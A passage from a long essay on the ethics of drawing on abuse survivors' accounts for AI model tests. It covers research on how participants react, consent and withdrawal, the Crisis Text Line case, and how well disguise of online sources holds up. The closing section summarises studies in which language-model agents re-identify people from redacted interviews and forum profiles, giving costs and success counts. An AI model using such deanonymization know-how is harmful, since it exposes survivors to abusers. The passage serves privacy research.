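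Researchers often cite this mix of distress and benefit as a reason not to worry. Waechter, Kumanayaka and colleagues (2019) make the argument most plainly in *Maltreatment history, trauma symptoms and research reactivity among adolescents*, which analyses the reactions of 382 teenagers in the child protection system of a large Canadian city. On a scale from 0 to 6, teenagers with serious symptoms rated the questions as more distressing than the others did (2.76 against 2.02), but also said they had gained more (3.81 against 3.30). They conclude that the balance of risk and reward stays the same for the more troubled teenagers, because both rise together.

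Their data support a weaker claim. Distress and gain rose together across the whole group, but the correlation was 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The teenagers with the most severe history of maltreatment were more distressed than the rest and reported no greater gain, although they were more likely to say they would still have agreed to take part. Teenagers who found the questionnaire more upsetting than they had expected did not gain more from it. An average benefit also doesn't make up for the distress of someone who did not benefit.

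The finding about unexpected upset suggests that survivors should know beforehand what they will be asked. Reynolds, Anyadike-Danes and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sexual Trauma Research*, think such warning may be why the students they surveyed at two universities in Northern Ireland coped as well as they did. The invitation said that the survey was about unwanted sexual experiences. The questions themselves were explicit. Of the 469 students in the analysis, 276 reported at least one such experience since starting university, and they saw as much benefit in the survey as the others did and no more drawbacks.

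Their emotional reactions were worse, though, averaging 3.31 on a five-point scale where higher is better, compared with 3.68 for students with no such experience. Reynolds and colleagues read a score near the middle as neutral and state in their abstract that the students who had been through such an experience did not react negatively. That is too generous, because individual scores had a standard deviation of about one point, so many of these students probably scored on the negative side of the scale.

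### What the averages leave out

An average can change only slightly even when some people react well and others badly. McMurtrie describes a study in which researchers asked adolescents about suicidal thoughts over several visits. About half had fewer symptoms over time, 29% stayed the same and 21% got slightly worse. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of those 21% would have got worse anyway. In an online survey of 3,620 Australian adults about mental health and suicide, average stress fell, but 2.5% of participants, or about 90 people, became more distressed.

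Results also vary widely between studies. *Developing Guidelines for Conducting Stigma Research With Transgender and Nonbinary Individuals* cites a meta-analysis in which about 25% of adults reported some distressing effect of taking part in trauma research, such as unexpected upset or unwanted thoughts. The middle half of the results ran from 4.3% to 50%, so quoting only one end of that range could make taking part look much safer or riskier than the results as a whole suggest.

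The ratings leave out people who dropped out before giving one. In Northern Ireland, 1,760 students began the survey, but the analysis included only the 469 who completed both the questions about sexual experiences and an optional questionnaire about their reactions. Any student who closed the browser at the first question about rape was therefore excluded. In the study of suicidal thoughts, 170 adolescents came to the first visit and 54 completed all five. Some of the others surely left for ordinary reasons, but the ratings can't show how many left because the questions distressed them.

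In the Canadian study, child protection agencies referred 1,910 teenagers. Screening ruled out many only because their case had closed, but it also removed those in secure custody and those with a current severe psychiatric illness. A third of the eligible teenagers refused. The team later set aside 179 participants whose answers suggested they were denying or exaggerating. The published averages therefore describe one in five of the teenagers referred, and those in the worst condition were never in the study. Waechter and colleagues acknowledge this and ask for research on that group.

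Follow-up is usually short. In many studies, participants give a rating within minutes and are never contacted again. The few studies that do follow up later are mildly reassuring. In one experiment, questions about sexual violation slightly lowered students' positive feelings, but the effect had faded two weeks later. McMurtrie found no evidence of lasting distress in the longer studies he reviewed, but Reynolds and colleagues note a shortage of research on delayed reactions.

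The largest gap in the research concerns people still in danger. Only one of the 37 studies in McMurtrie's review drew its participants from domestic violence shelters, and it had 55 women. Six of the ten experiments used undergraduates. *The Burden of Research on Trauma for Respondents* also mentions a study that recruited 236 women unusually soon after a partner had abused them, typically 26 days after the incident that led to an arrest. But the police had already intervened in those cases, which may not be true for a woman who reads a recruitment notice on a phone her husband checks.

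For a survivor who still lives with an abusive husband, the main risk of taking part in a survey is that he finds out. She may rate the survey as interesting and not at all upsetting, and he may still find the confirmation email that night, so a questionnaire about her feelings would not detect a failure to keep her participation secret. *A scoping review of recommendations in the English language on conducting research* (Jefferson, Stanhope and colleagues, 2021) collected advice on this problem from 145 articles on research with people who have experienced trauma, only two of which dealt specifically with survivors of partner violence. It recommends that researchers assume an abuser will see the recruitment material and keep it vague, leave no messages about the study, and agree on a code word that means "I have to stop". It also recommends that they scatter domestic violence organisations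 among unrelated ones on the sheet of support services.

Even a study in which nobody reacts badly cannot rule out serious harm. Suppose 100 survivors take part and none has a serious reaction, such as a suicidal crisis. If the true rate were 3%, each participant would have a 97% chance of avoiding one, and the chance that all 100 would avoid one is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the study therefore cannot exclude rates up to about 3%. This shortcut is called the *rule of three*. If *n* people take part and the event never happens, the upper limit on its true rate is roughly 3/*n*.

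By this rule, even if none of the 62 survivors of physical assault whom Griffin and colleagues studied had a serious reaction, the true rate could still be up to about 5%. Showing that fewer than one person in a thousand has a serious reaction takes about 3,000 participants with no cases. The rule also applies only if the participants resemble the people a tester will recruit, and if the researchers would have noticed a serious reaction that came a week later. In most of the studies above, the researchers could not have noticed a reaction that late.

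### How far this applies to model testing

Survivors can become part of a model test in four ways. They can tell their stories for the test, or testers can reuse accounts they gave elsewhere. They can also read a model's reply to an account of what happened to them, or work as raters and score hundreds of replies.

The research best covers people telling what happened to them, though in these studies they often did so by ticking boxes. The students in Northern Ireland marked whether each kind of experience had happened to them never, once, twice or more often, and then gave some details of the circumstances. A test builder needs more than that, because a realistic scenario depends on details such as what the man wrote in his text message and how the woman phrased her question. Writing such an account is probably somewhere between filling in a questionnaire and being interviewed. The results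 for interviews are still fairly favourable, so it is reasonable to expect that most adults who volunteer to write about past abuse, and who are now safe, could do so without lasting harm.

Survivors' motives may also matter. The students' top reason for taking part was to help others. Survivors might feel the same about making chatbots safer, or they might feel used if they learned that their account had mainly helped a large company sell a product. The findings on benefit come from research that participants could see as helping other survivors, so a tester should not assume that commercial work will feel as worthwhile.

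None of these studies measures the effect of reusing people's accounts without their knowledge. Every participant knew about the study and could stop taking part. A woman whose forum post ends up in a test set doesn't have that choice, and DiLillo's explanation of why trauma research is safe doesn't apply to her. If she never finds out, the reuse won't distress her, but her former partner may still recognise her from the text.

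If a survivor does find her own words in a public dataset, the closest evidence on how it might affect her comes from people who read old records about themselves. *The LifeStories project* followed people who had lived in Swiss infant care institutions over the long term. Its researchers arranged counselling for six participants, about 5%, and five of the six needed it after looking at archived information. The comparison is loose, because the records concerned early childhood and other people had written them. The project also had psychologists on site, whereas a survivor who comes across her words in a dataset will probably be alone.

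Reading a model's reply is different, because the effect depends on what the reply says. According to the International Society for Traumatic Stress Studies' *Trauma Disclosure Fact Sheet* (2026), disclosure helps most when the survivor leads it and the listener is supportive, while pressure and judgement from others make it less helpful. In Relias Media's *Consent, confidentiality key in PTSD research*, the psychologist Jennifer Freyd similarly warns that an interviewer could do real damage by telling someone who says she was raped that it was long ago and she should be over it.

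Trauma researchers train their interviewers not to talk like that. But a tester sends a message to find out how the model will answer, and a red-teamer hopes for a bad answer. The favourable findings therefore depend on a decent listener, which testers cannot guarantee. A callous reply may hurt less from a machine than from a person, or more if the survivor has told the machine something she has told nobody else. Testers can avoid most of this risk if, like Prakash and colleagues, they show survivors only replies to other people's questions and read those replies first.

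Scoring hundreds of replies is the task least like taking part in trauma research. Participants usually answer questions once, about their own lives, while raters read about other people's lives, or invented ones, day after day. The closest study in McMurtrie's review is an experiment in which women students answered questions about trauma every day for 30 days. Their distress and PTSD symptoms rose slightly, and most tolerated it well. But they were free to leave, whereas a contractor paid by the item loses money each time she stops. Studies of people who review such material for a living are a better guide to this work than any study of research participants.

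### Whether to leave survivors out

Jaffe, Hein and DiLillo surveyed 123 trauma researchers for *How Concerned Are Institutional Review Boards About Trauma-Related Research?* and found that 60.2% had faced concerns from an ethics board about asking people about past trauma. For 13.9%, a board had refused to approve a study on those grounds. Researchers with a grievance were probably more likely to answer, so the true shares may be lower. Some boards had asked researchers to put sensitive questions in a clinical interview instead of an online form, so that someone could watch for distress. Given what is known about interviews, this precaution may well increase distress.

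Most survivors are not as fragile as the worry about harming them implies, and Reynolds and colleagues argue that treating them all as traumatised misrepresents them and is itself unethical. Excluding them also does harm that a review board doesn't see. Jaffe, Hein and DiLillo point out that not asking can suggest to victims that their trauma is unworthy of study or should stay hidden. In model testing, exclusion leaves the judgement of what is safe to people who have never lived through abuse. To keep survivors out of rating work, a company would also have to ask every applicant about past abuse, which is more intrusive than most of the rating tasks.

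There are also serious reasons for caution. People with PTSD react more strongly, and researchers have often screened out those in the worst condition. Much of the reassuring work comes from trauma researchers, who need ethics boards to approve their studies, and Reynolds and colleagues say they hope their results will make boards less hesitant. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at how the researchers describe unfavourable numbers. Researchers also can't rely on complaints to alert them to harm. *Adapting a consensus process for survivors of domestic abuse and child maltreatment* (2025), which concerns survivors who help to plan research, notes that few people report it when such involvement goes wrong.

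The good results also came from studies with safeguards. In Canada, research assistants watched for signs of distress, stayed with any teenager who showed them and had clinicians to call. Every participant left with a list of helplines. Waechter and colleagues also describe a study of school-age children. Before it began, the researchers checked that each child understood they could skip a question, take a break or stop without a "good reason". Only 1.6% of the children judged the experience negatively. A company that sends survivors a web form without any such safeguards cannot cite those studies as evidence that its form is safe.

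On this evidence, a history of abuse is a poor reason to turn an adult away. Present danger is a better reason, at least until the testing team can contact the person without the abuser seeing. The team's own lack of preparation is also a better reason. A team that can offer only a live conversation with an unpredictable model, and nobody to call afterwards, should work from invented scenarios until it can offer something better.

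## What would valid consent to this use require?

An adult survivor who is now safe can usually decide for herself whether to contribute to a model test. Her agreement means little unless she has the relevant facts, understands them, can refuse without losing anything, knows which uses she is agreeing to and can change her mind later. Research ethics and data protection law both require roughly these conditions. They are all harder to meet in model testing than in an interview study, mainly because a test item can last longer than the project that produced it.

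The Murad Code (2022), named after the Yazidi survivor Nadia Murad, is a voluntary code of conduct for people who gather or use information about sexual violence in war or systematic persecution. Its drafters consulted survivors at every stage and consider many of its standards equally valid for other crimes.

In April 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, issued draft guidelines on research under EU data protection law. The guidelines separate consent to take part in a study from consent to the processing of personal data (EDPB, 2026). Both requests can appear on one form, but people must be able to tell them apart. A survivor who agrees to an interview has not agreed to everything a tester might do with the transcript.

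### Telling survivors what they are agreeing to

Suppose the scenario writer had asked permission from the woman who posted about the café instead of copying her message. She would need to know that her words will go to a model, perhaps several, and that each model's owner may keep a copy. She would also need to know that raters will read her words and that a red-teamer may rewrite them in the voice of the man who stalked her. The team must tell her that it may publish the scores and the model's replies, that a company may make money from the result, and that removing names does not guarantee anonymity.

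Nobody can tell a survivor about uses that have not been thought of yet. A scenario written to test today's chatbot could later be used to test a voice assistant or to help check an AI judge. A developer could also train its next model on the test conversations that went badly, which is a different use from testing and needs a separate consent question.

The EDPB describes two ways to get consent when future uses are unknown. With *broad consent*, a person agrees to future projects within a stated area, which can be a field such as oncology or an aim such as finding better treatments. "Scientific research" alone is too vague. By that standard, "testing how chatbots answer people whose partners stalk them" is probably specific enough, and "improving AI" is not. With *dynamic consent*, researchers ask the person again about each new project.

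Broad consent also needs safeguards to make up for what people don't know when they sign. The EDPB suggests a web page or newsletter about each new project, an expiry date, and an oversight body that includes a representative of the participants. In one of its examples, hospitals collect patients' data for research for five years and then ask for consent again.

A newsletter about tests on stalking could endanger a survivor whose abuser reads her email. A tester could instead post updates on a page she can visit from a safe device, agree with her on how to make contact, and treat silence as a refusal. If a team can't offer a secure way to stay in touch, the Murad Code requires it to tell the survivor before she shares anything.

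Survivors may also read every word of a form and still not understand it. The Murad Code project's *In Our Own Words* (2025) collects survivors' views on people who come to document what happened to them. Tatymuk, a survivor from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, guesses that only 1% of survivors can stop an interviewer and say they don't understand. Even as a guess, this is a good reason not to take silence for understanding. Testers could ask the survivor to explain the plan back, and could show her a finished scenario with a bad reply next to it.

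A survivor should also see what the team has written from her account. Alisa Kovalenko, a survivor from Ukraine, describes a man who wrote an article about her without asking and got the story badly wrong. After that, she told nobody for a long time. Test builders change stories on purpose. They might turn a stalked woman into a jealous wife who wants to track her husband, to test whether the model detects the difference. A survivor may not mind such changes, but she should know about them before she agrees.

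A survivor with an open court case has another reason to be careful. The Murad Code warns that lawyers can use records of earlier interviews to argue that a survivor's account is inconsistent or that someone influenced it. Her former partner's lawyer might want the interview notes behind an altered scenario, even though the scenario itself isn't testimony.

### Freedom to refuse

According to the EDPB, researchers should not rely on consent if they doubt that people are free to refuse. It mentions prisoners, school pupils and unemployed people as groups where an imbalance of power might raise that doubt. A woman in a shelter might fear losing her room if she refuses to give staff her story, and a rater might fear losing her next contract if she refuses her manager's suggestion to turn her own experience into a test item. Someone with no say over the room or the contract should make the request,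 and should not tell the staff or the manager who refused.

People who work with survivors disagree about how to invite them. The Murad Code favours creating safe ways for survivors to come forward, because an unexpected approach can put them in danger and make refusal harder. *Trauma research and the Institutional Review Board* (2013), from the APA's trauma psychology division (Division 56), argues that ethics boards often take such caution too far. It describes a board that thought merely asking people whether they would like to join a study with a trauma questionnaire might be coercive, and proposed a poster instead.

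Both positions make sense for the people they were written about. An invitation is unlikely to harm a student in a university study, but it could endanger a woman whose husband checks her phone. A tester who recruits online usually can't tell which of the two will read the message, so an open call through a survivors' organisation is safer.

Division 56 also cites a large US telephone survey whose interviewers told people that they could skip any question. Fewer than 1% skipped the questions about violence between people, but more than 15% skipped those about their socioeconomic status. People do use the freedom to refuse, and they may skip questions that researchers don't expect them to. A survivor should therefore be able to withhold any detail, even one as ordinary as her job.

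### Whether to pay

Under the Murad Code, nobody may offer a benefit in exchange for a survivor's information, but those who collect it should try to cover her costs of taking part. *In Our Own Words* quotes a survivor from the Democratic Republic of the Congo who says that poverty makes survivors feel obliged to talk, and another who would rather have respect than a transport allowance. Others are angry that they receive too little. A Syrian survivor complains that human rights organisations receive assistance because of detainees' stories and don't share it with them.

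Survivor-led groups in the anti-trafficking movement have long argued that organisations should pay survivors for their expertise as they would pay any other consultant. This fits model testing better than the Murad Code's rule does. The code was written for investigators, journalists and aid workers, and a witness who took money for her evidence could lose credibility in court. A company that pays its engineers, clinicians and raters to build a commercial product but asks survivors to work for nothing treats the survivors' contribution as worth less than everyone else's.

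Payment could still lead a poor survivor to agree to something she would otherwise refuse. The EDPB accepts payment that replaces lost earnings, but thinks consent is more likely to be doubtful when the payment is a significant part of someone's regular income. By that test, $100 is more likely to cast doubt on a survivor's consent if her income is low.

Testers can reduce the pressure by paying survivors for their time rather than for what they disclose. A survivor who spends two hours on an interview and one hour checking a scenario would receive three hours' pay at a consultant's rate, even if she left out the worst parts, refused every public use or withdrew the next day. A bonus for more detailed or more shocking accounts would reward her for telling more than she wanted to.

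### Withdrawing from a fixed test set

Test builders have a reason to dislike withdrawals, because they want to give every model the same items, so that a higher score means a better model and not an easier test. But a large set can lose a few items with little effect on scores. Suppose a model passes 150 of 200 items, or 75%, and three survivors then withdraw one item each. Its score on the remaining 197 would be between 74.6% and 76.1%, depending on how many of the three it had passed. If the team kept the result for each item, it can recalculate earlier models' scores in the same way without needing the survivors' words.

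Removing items can change a score more when the set is small. If a model passes 15 of 20 items and three are then removed, its score on the remaining 17 could be anywhere from 70.6% to 88.2%. A team with a small set should collect spare items from the start.

Under EU law, a team's use of data before consent is withdrawn remains lawful, so the team need not retract a published score. According to the EDPB, it must stop using the data after the withdrawal and delete or anonymise them, unless it has another legal ground for keeping them. The summary of the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) describes an exception to the right to erasure where deletion would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. A team that would lose one item in 200 could hardly rely on this exception.

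Copies outside the team's control are the main obstacle to withdrawing consent. Once a set is public, strangers can download it and developers can train models on it, and a withdrawal will not undo either. The Murad Code lets survivors withdraw at any time, but requires the people holding the information to explain beforehand what a withdrawal can still achieve, and then to do what they promised.

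### Crisis Text Line and Loris

In January 2022, Politico reported that Crisis Text Line, a US nonprofit that supports people in crisis by text message, had been giving data from its conversations to the company Loris.ai. Loris used the data, with identifying details removed, to develop AI systems that help customer service agents understand the sentiment in chats, according to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*. The privacy group EPIC noted that the partnership included financial support and part ownership of Loris.

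The helpline first defended the arrangement, noting that it had removed personal details and that EPIC itself had called it "a model steward of personal data". EPIC replied that the quotation, from a 2018 letter, was out of context. The Verge's *Crisis Text Line stops sharing conversation data with AI company* (2022) reported that the letter was based on a discussion about sharing data with academic researchers, not on a technical review. By 31 January, three days after Politico's report, the helpline had stopped sharing the data. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, danah boyd, a founding board member and former chair, wrote that the board had concluded it was "wrong to share texter data with Loris.ai".

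Three years later the chief executive gave a fuller defence of the organisation in *Response From Crisis Text Line* (Trujillo, 2025). Trujillo writes that the helpline never made money from personally identifiable information. It had hoped that its methods for calming people down could help elsewhere and might bring in revenue for the service, but it gained nothing financially. According to Trujillo, Loris had no access to the data after early 2020, and in 2022 the helpline made it return or delete what it had. Trujillo discloses having worked for Omidyar Network, which invested in Loris.

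Trujillo still regards accepted terms as consent to research. At the start of a conversation, every texter receives a link to the privacy policy, which she must accept to use the service. The policy opens with a plain-language summary that mentions research on anonymised data, and a texter can have her records deleted by texting DELETE. An ethics board has overseen the organisation's own research since 2023. Trujillo also makes a serious case for using the data. Answers to the helpline's optional survey suggest that two-thirds of texters have no access to professional mental health support, so studies of patients in treatment would miss them.

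Under these terms, a person in crisis can't refuse the research without also refusing the help. Silicon Republic reported concerns that users may not have understood what they were agreeing to, but even a texter who understood the terms would have had no real choice. Under the EDPB draft, a service can't require consent to research as a condition of help unless the research is necessary for that help. European law doesn't ordinarily govern a US helpline for US texters, but the same reasoning applies.

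Anonymity doesn't solve the problem either, because people can object to the purpose their messages serve even when their names are removed. EPIC argued that commercial use of such conversations crosses an ethical line however thoroughly they are anonymized. A texter might accept a suicide researcher studying her messages but still object to a company using them to soothe angry customers.

A test builder who wants helpline conversations faces the same difficulty, even if the test is meant to make chatbots safer for people in crisis. The Murad Code bars people from pressing support services for information that survivors have not agreed to share. A helpline could instead ask survivors for consent separately, once the immediate danger has passed. Crisis Text Line already offers texters a survey after the conversation, and it could ask about model testing then or some days later, without the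 answer affecting future help.

Through OurDataHelps, a US project for suicide research, people can choose to give researchers access to their social media posts and answer questions about their mental health. Relatives can also donate the posts of someone who died by suicide. For a research exercise in 2021, the organisers let teams analyse donated posts only inside a secure computing environment. Donors know what the project is for, and people who decline lose no service.

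People who donate their posts are probably more trusting of researchers than other people are, and perhaps further from their crisis, so a test built from donated posts would underrepresent the people who most need a good answer. Someone who donates posts for research on predicting suicide also hasn't agreed to have them rewritten as chatbot tests, so a test builder would have to ask for that consent separately.

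### Whether public posts are free to use

US rules on human subjects give the most support to the view that testers may use whatever is public. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), private information includes information about behaviour in a setting where people can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording, and information that someone provided for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect to stay out of public view. This definition covers a text to a helpline but usually not a post on an open forum.

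That side also has practical arguments. Many posters use throwaway accounts and will never see a request for consent. A message about the post could also reach an abuser who has access to the account. And if testers used only posts from people they could reach, they would miss many of the rarer forms of abuse.

The case against starts from the audience a poster has in mind. In *AoIR Ethics Panel 2*, which Zimmer and Hård af Segerstad (2021) organised for the Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR), Casey Fiesler and colleagues argued that Reddit's anonymity encourages people to speak freely. Those people may not have imagined that someone would collect and quote their words outside the community they wrote for. Joseph Reagle added that some posters later delete what they wrote, and that researchers can overlook this. If a woman posts to other survivors at night and deletes the post in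 the morning, that is a fairly clear sign that she does not want it used.

The association's own guidelines ask researchers to judge each case individually, and to take more care the more vulnerable the people are. At the same panel, Martyna Gliniecka described her study of young people's conversations about health on Reddit. She obtained an exemption from ethics review because the posts were public and not identifiable. She thought the exemption did not end her responsibility, so she then consulted a youth advisory board and research on what users think of such studies.

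EU law is stricter about certain kinds of information, including information about health and sex life. Researchers may use it without consent if the person has "manifestly" made it public, which the EDPB treats as a high bar. Researchers should check that the poster made an active choice and knew from the platform's settings that anyone could read the post. The exception doesn't apply if a friend posted the information. Utrecht University's *Special types of personal data* tells the university's researchers that the source must be one where people don't expect any privacy. In comments on the EDPB draft, a bioethics group in Toulouse said such cases should be exceptional and justified.

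This protection covers survivors unevenly, because being a victim of abuse is not itself a sensitive category. A post about rape or a suicide attempt will nearly always reveal something about the writer's sex life or health, but the post about the café might reveal neither. The law could therefore protect that post less, even though the man it describes could recognise it at once. A tester would still need a legal basis for using it, most likely a *legitimate interest*, which the tester must weigh against the poster's interests and reasonable expectations.

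Research gets favourable treatment in that weighing, but the EDPB's *Scientific research* (2026) limits this to work that is genuinely scientific. Commercially funded work can qualify; the law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the draft accepts a drug company's clinical trial but excludes a retailer's analysis of its sales. A published benchmark with open methods looks more like the trial, while a private check before a product launch looks more like the sales analysis. A company that avoids US ethics review on the grounds that it is only checking a product would struggle to convince a European regulator that the same test is science.

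The Murad Code also applies to public material. Under it, anyone who finds a survivor's account online should try to establish what the survivor agreed to or intended. If they can't, they should not use the account unless they can deal properly with the risks. The Murad Code project launched a separate guide for online investigators in December 2025. CIR reviewed the draft, and its *A milestone in standards for CRSV investigations* lists consent, "direct or indirect", among the things investigators must consider.

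These positions conflict less if one distinguishes reading a post from copying it. Reading a hundred public posts to learn how stalking victims describe their fears takes little from any of them, but copying a post into a dataset uses the poster's own words and leaves a copy that she can't delete. Testers can get most of the benefit from reading, and should copy only with permission. If asking would itself be dangerous, it is better to write a new scenario.

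### People who have not agreed or cannot agree

A survivor can give permission for her own part of the story, but her child, her friend and her former partner are in it too. The tester can't ask the former partner, because he would learn from the request what she had said. EU law also restricts the use of personal data about criminal offences, and private organisations need explicit legal authority for it, which the survivor's consent can't supply. It is less clear whether the restriction covers an accusation that no court has examined, but a tester avoids the problem by making the man unrecognisable. Most other people can be left out of the scenario. For example, a test of whether a model gives good advice on tracking doesn't need to include the friend who accidentally revealed the survivor's new address.

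When the survivor is a child, researchers usually get a parent's permission and then ask the child. This fails when the parent is the abuser, or would tell the abuser. Under the Murad Code, an expert should assess whether a child can take part in the decision, and the team must find out what the law requires of guardians. Only people with proven experience may interview children. Few AI testing teams will have such people, but teams rarely need a child's own account. Adults who were abused as children can describe what they would have typed at twelve, and child protection workers can write scenarios. If a team does use a child's account, it should ask for consent again when the child becomes an adult.

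The dead have almost no legal protection here, because neither the Common Rule nor EU data protection law covers them. A suicide note or a murdered woman's messages could therefore go into a test without breaching either, though other laws may apply. The Murad Code extends some of its protections to victims who did not survive.

Testers can ask a dead person's relatives for consent, but the relatives may disagree with each other, and in a domestic murder one of them may be the killer. A mother who donates her son's last messages may also reveal what he kept from her or what he wrote about his wife. Unless the person left clear wishes, testers should only learn from such material, not quote it, even if one relative agrees.

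### A consent form with separate choices

A single signature can't express the difference between letting a scenario writer learn from an account and letting the whole world download it. A better form asks about each use and each audience separately, and treats an empty box as a refusal. The woman in the stalking example might fill it in like this:

| What the team may do with her account | Its own staff | Companies named on the form | Anyone, through public release |
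|---|---|---|---|
| Use it as background: writers learn from it but copy no wording or unusual detail | Yes | No | Not offered |
| Turn it into a reworded scenario | Yes | Yes | No |
| Quote her exact words | No | No | No |

The middle column matters because a scenario leaves the team when someone sends it to another company's model. She has agreed to that for the reworded version, which mentions no café or text message and describes a man who knows which shop she is in. She leaves empty a separate box for permission to train models on the scenario. In the box for contact details, she gives a friend's number and a neutral subject to mention.

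The form also gives dates. If she signs on 1 March 2027, the team promises to show her the scenario by 15 March and to send nothing to any company before 15 April. If she withdraws before 15 April, nobody outside the team will have seen her account. Survivors who agree to public release, planned for 1 June, can still keep their words out of the published set if they withdraw by 15 May.

The form must not imply that the right to withdraw ends on those dates, because under EU law it has no deadline. It should explain that if someone withdraws later, the team will stop using the scenario, remove it from future versions and ask the named companies to delete their copies, but can't recall copies that strangers have downloaded. If an account was used as background, the team can destroy the notes, but the writer may still remember it.

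How she receives the consent form also matters. The World Health Organization's guidance on domestic violence research, *Putting Women First* (2001), makes the safety of participants and researchers the overriding concern. A form with "stalking" in its title could put her in danger if her abuser found it in her house. The team could read it aloud in a private call and record her answers, so that she has no form to hide at home.

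Exact quotations in a public test set need a second round of consent, given once survivors can see their words in context. *In Our Own Words* did this. The project had chosen quotations from 37 survivors whom its lead consultant had met. When it went back to them with a draft, one person withdrew and some others could not be reached or could not attend a meeting, so it removed five survivors' quotations. It then asked the other 32 to confirm or withdraw their consent, check the wording and choose how the publication would identify them. If a test builder lost survivors at the same rate, it would need to start with about 116 to publish quotations from 100.

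## How easily can a survivor be identified once names are removed?

A survivor's former partner can identify her from an account without names more easily than a stranger can, because he only has to recognise events he took part in, while a stranger has to work out which of millions of people it describes. In the stalking example, the text about the café is enough for him to identify her, even if the scenario contains no name, town or date.

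The two searchers also use different details. A stranger needs facts that appear somewhere else under the survivor's name, such as her job, her town or something she has published. A former partner can use facts that aren't online, such as what he said during an argument or which friend gave away her address. Removing names and places leaves those private details in, so it protects her less from him, the person most likely to hurt her, than from a stranger. A man who merely suspects that his partner has talked about him may also punish her for a scenario based on another woman's life.

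People who know a community can be very good at recognising its members in a disguised account. Bruckman's *Studying the Amateur Artist* gives the example of a book by the journalist Julian Dibbell about LambdaMOO, an online world where he had earlier reported on a virtual rape. Dibbell changed the members' names, most of which were already pseudonyms, and rewrote some of their descriptions. Members then made a chart of who was who together and shared it with anyone interested. They generally understood that the disguise was for their benefit, but they enjoyed the detective work too much to stop. The disguise still protected them from outsiders.

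### Disguising a quotation

Bruckman's *Ethical Guidelines for Research Online* (2002) sets out four levels of disguise. With no disguise, the researcher credits people by name or pseudonym, with their permission. Light disguise changes names and some other details but identifies the group and allows word-for-word quotations. Members of the group may guess who is meant, and an outsider could probably find out with a little investigation. Complete disguise leaves the group unnamed, omits any quotation that a search could trace and may add false details. Nobody but the person described should be able to recognise her, even by deliberately looking for her. Moderate disguise is a compromise between light and complete disguise.

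Only complete disguise would protect a survivor from being identified by a former partner. But complete disguise is defined by its result, and a researcher can easily believe they have achieved it when they haven't.

Reagle (2022), in *Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research*, used three search services to look for the original posts behind 22 research reports based on Reddit. Three of the reports quoted posts word for word without usernames, and he traced sources in all three. In the other 19, the researchers claimed to have reworded their quotations, and he traced sources in 11.

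Reagle counted a report as traced if he found even one of its sources, which makes rewording look less useful than it was. If his figures for each report are added together, he found 38 of the 41 sources that were quoted verbatim and about 53 of the 135 that the authors said they had reworded.

Many of those rewordings were also very slight. One report had added a single adjective to a phrase of 20 words, and another had changed little except punctuation. A third had reworded its quotations well enough to defeat Reagle's searches but printed the titles of the discussions they came from, which led him to all five sources. The researchers behind a fourth had swapped quotations in and out during revision, and probably each assumed that someone else had done the paraphrasing. The disguises that worked were mostly more thorough, or mixed their sources with posts from a dozen or more forums. For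 four reports, Reagle found source posts that their writers had since deleted.

Reagle advises researchers to test a disguise before publishing by searching for the original. Three of the authors he interviewed had done so, and two of their disguises worked. The third had stopped when an ordinary Google search found nothing, but Reagle found 12 of that report's 17 sources with narrower searches. Reagle and Gaur (2022), in *Recommendations for the Ethical Disguise of Online Sources*, add that researchers should replace unusual words, rebuild the sentences and keep a shared record of each quotation and its disguise. That record would lead anyone who obtained it to the survivors, so it needs more protection than the scenarios do.

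Reagle searched for posts but did not try to identify the people who wrote them. He knew of no case where a research report had led to harm for someone it quoted. But anyone who finds a post also finds the writer's username and everything else she has posted under it. A former partner who finds the post can read its original wording. Anyone can run such searches on the forum questions that Prakash and colleagues released publicly.

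### What AI has changed

Reagle did most of his searching by hand and looked for matching words, so he could miss an account that had been thoroughly reworded. A language model with web search can look for matching facts instead. It can read an account, pick out what is distinctive about the person, search for people who fit and compare them with the text. Skilled investigators could always do this, but it took them hours.

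Much of the evidence comes from 1,250 interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025, in which an AI interviewer asked people how they used AI at work. The company had removed names and some other details. The interviewees included 125 scientists, who described their research projects. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) tried to match those descriptions to publications. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. When Li reported the results, Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

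In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to identify people from the same interviews and from forum profiles. For the profiles, they chose people who had revealed who they were, for example by linking to their LinkedIn page. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then asked a model to work out who each person was, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile.

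*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) added two kinds of private material, conversations with ChatGPT and search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) later extended the search to all 1,250 of Anthropic's interviews.

| Study | Material | Matched | How the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Interviews with 24 scientists who mentioned publications | 6 | Compared interviews and publications by hand |
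| Lermen and colleagues | Interviews with 33 scientists who discussed past research | 9 | By hand |
| Ko and colleagues | The scientists' interviews | 6 | By hand, against public evidence |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 interviews | 43 | Same person named in at least three of four runs |
| Lermen and colleagues | 338 profiles from Hacker News, a technology forum | 226 | Users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages |
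| Lermen and colleagues | 25 academics on Reddit | 13 | Usernames contained real names |
| Lermen and colleagues | 36 Reddit users discussing careers | 9 | Users had posted their own LinkedIn pages |
| Ko and colleagues | 40 AOL search histories | 10 | By hand, against public evidence |
| Ko and colleagues | 30 ChatGPT conversations | 1 | Known group of at most 12 possible users |

The first four rows are not independent, because they concern the same set of interviews and may include many of the same people. No interviewee confirmed a match, so the results rest on the researchers' judgement or on a model repeatedly giving the same answer. Li, for example, examined seven matches that the model had marked as very high confidence and rejected one.

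The forum results are more certain, since the researchers knew the right answers. But they come from people who hadn't hidden their identities and had probably written less cautiously than someone in hiding. Lermen and colleagues say that these profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. The AOL figure isn't a general rate either, because Ko and colleagues picked those 40 histories from a far larger number for repeatedly referring to the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests.

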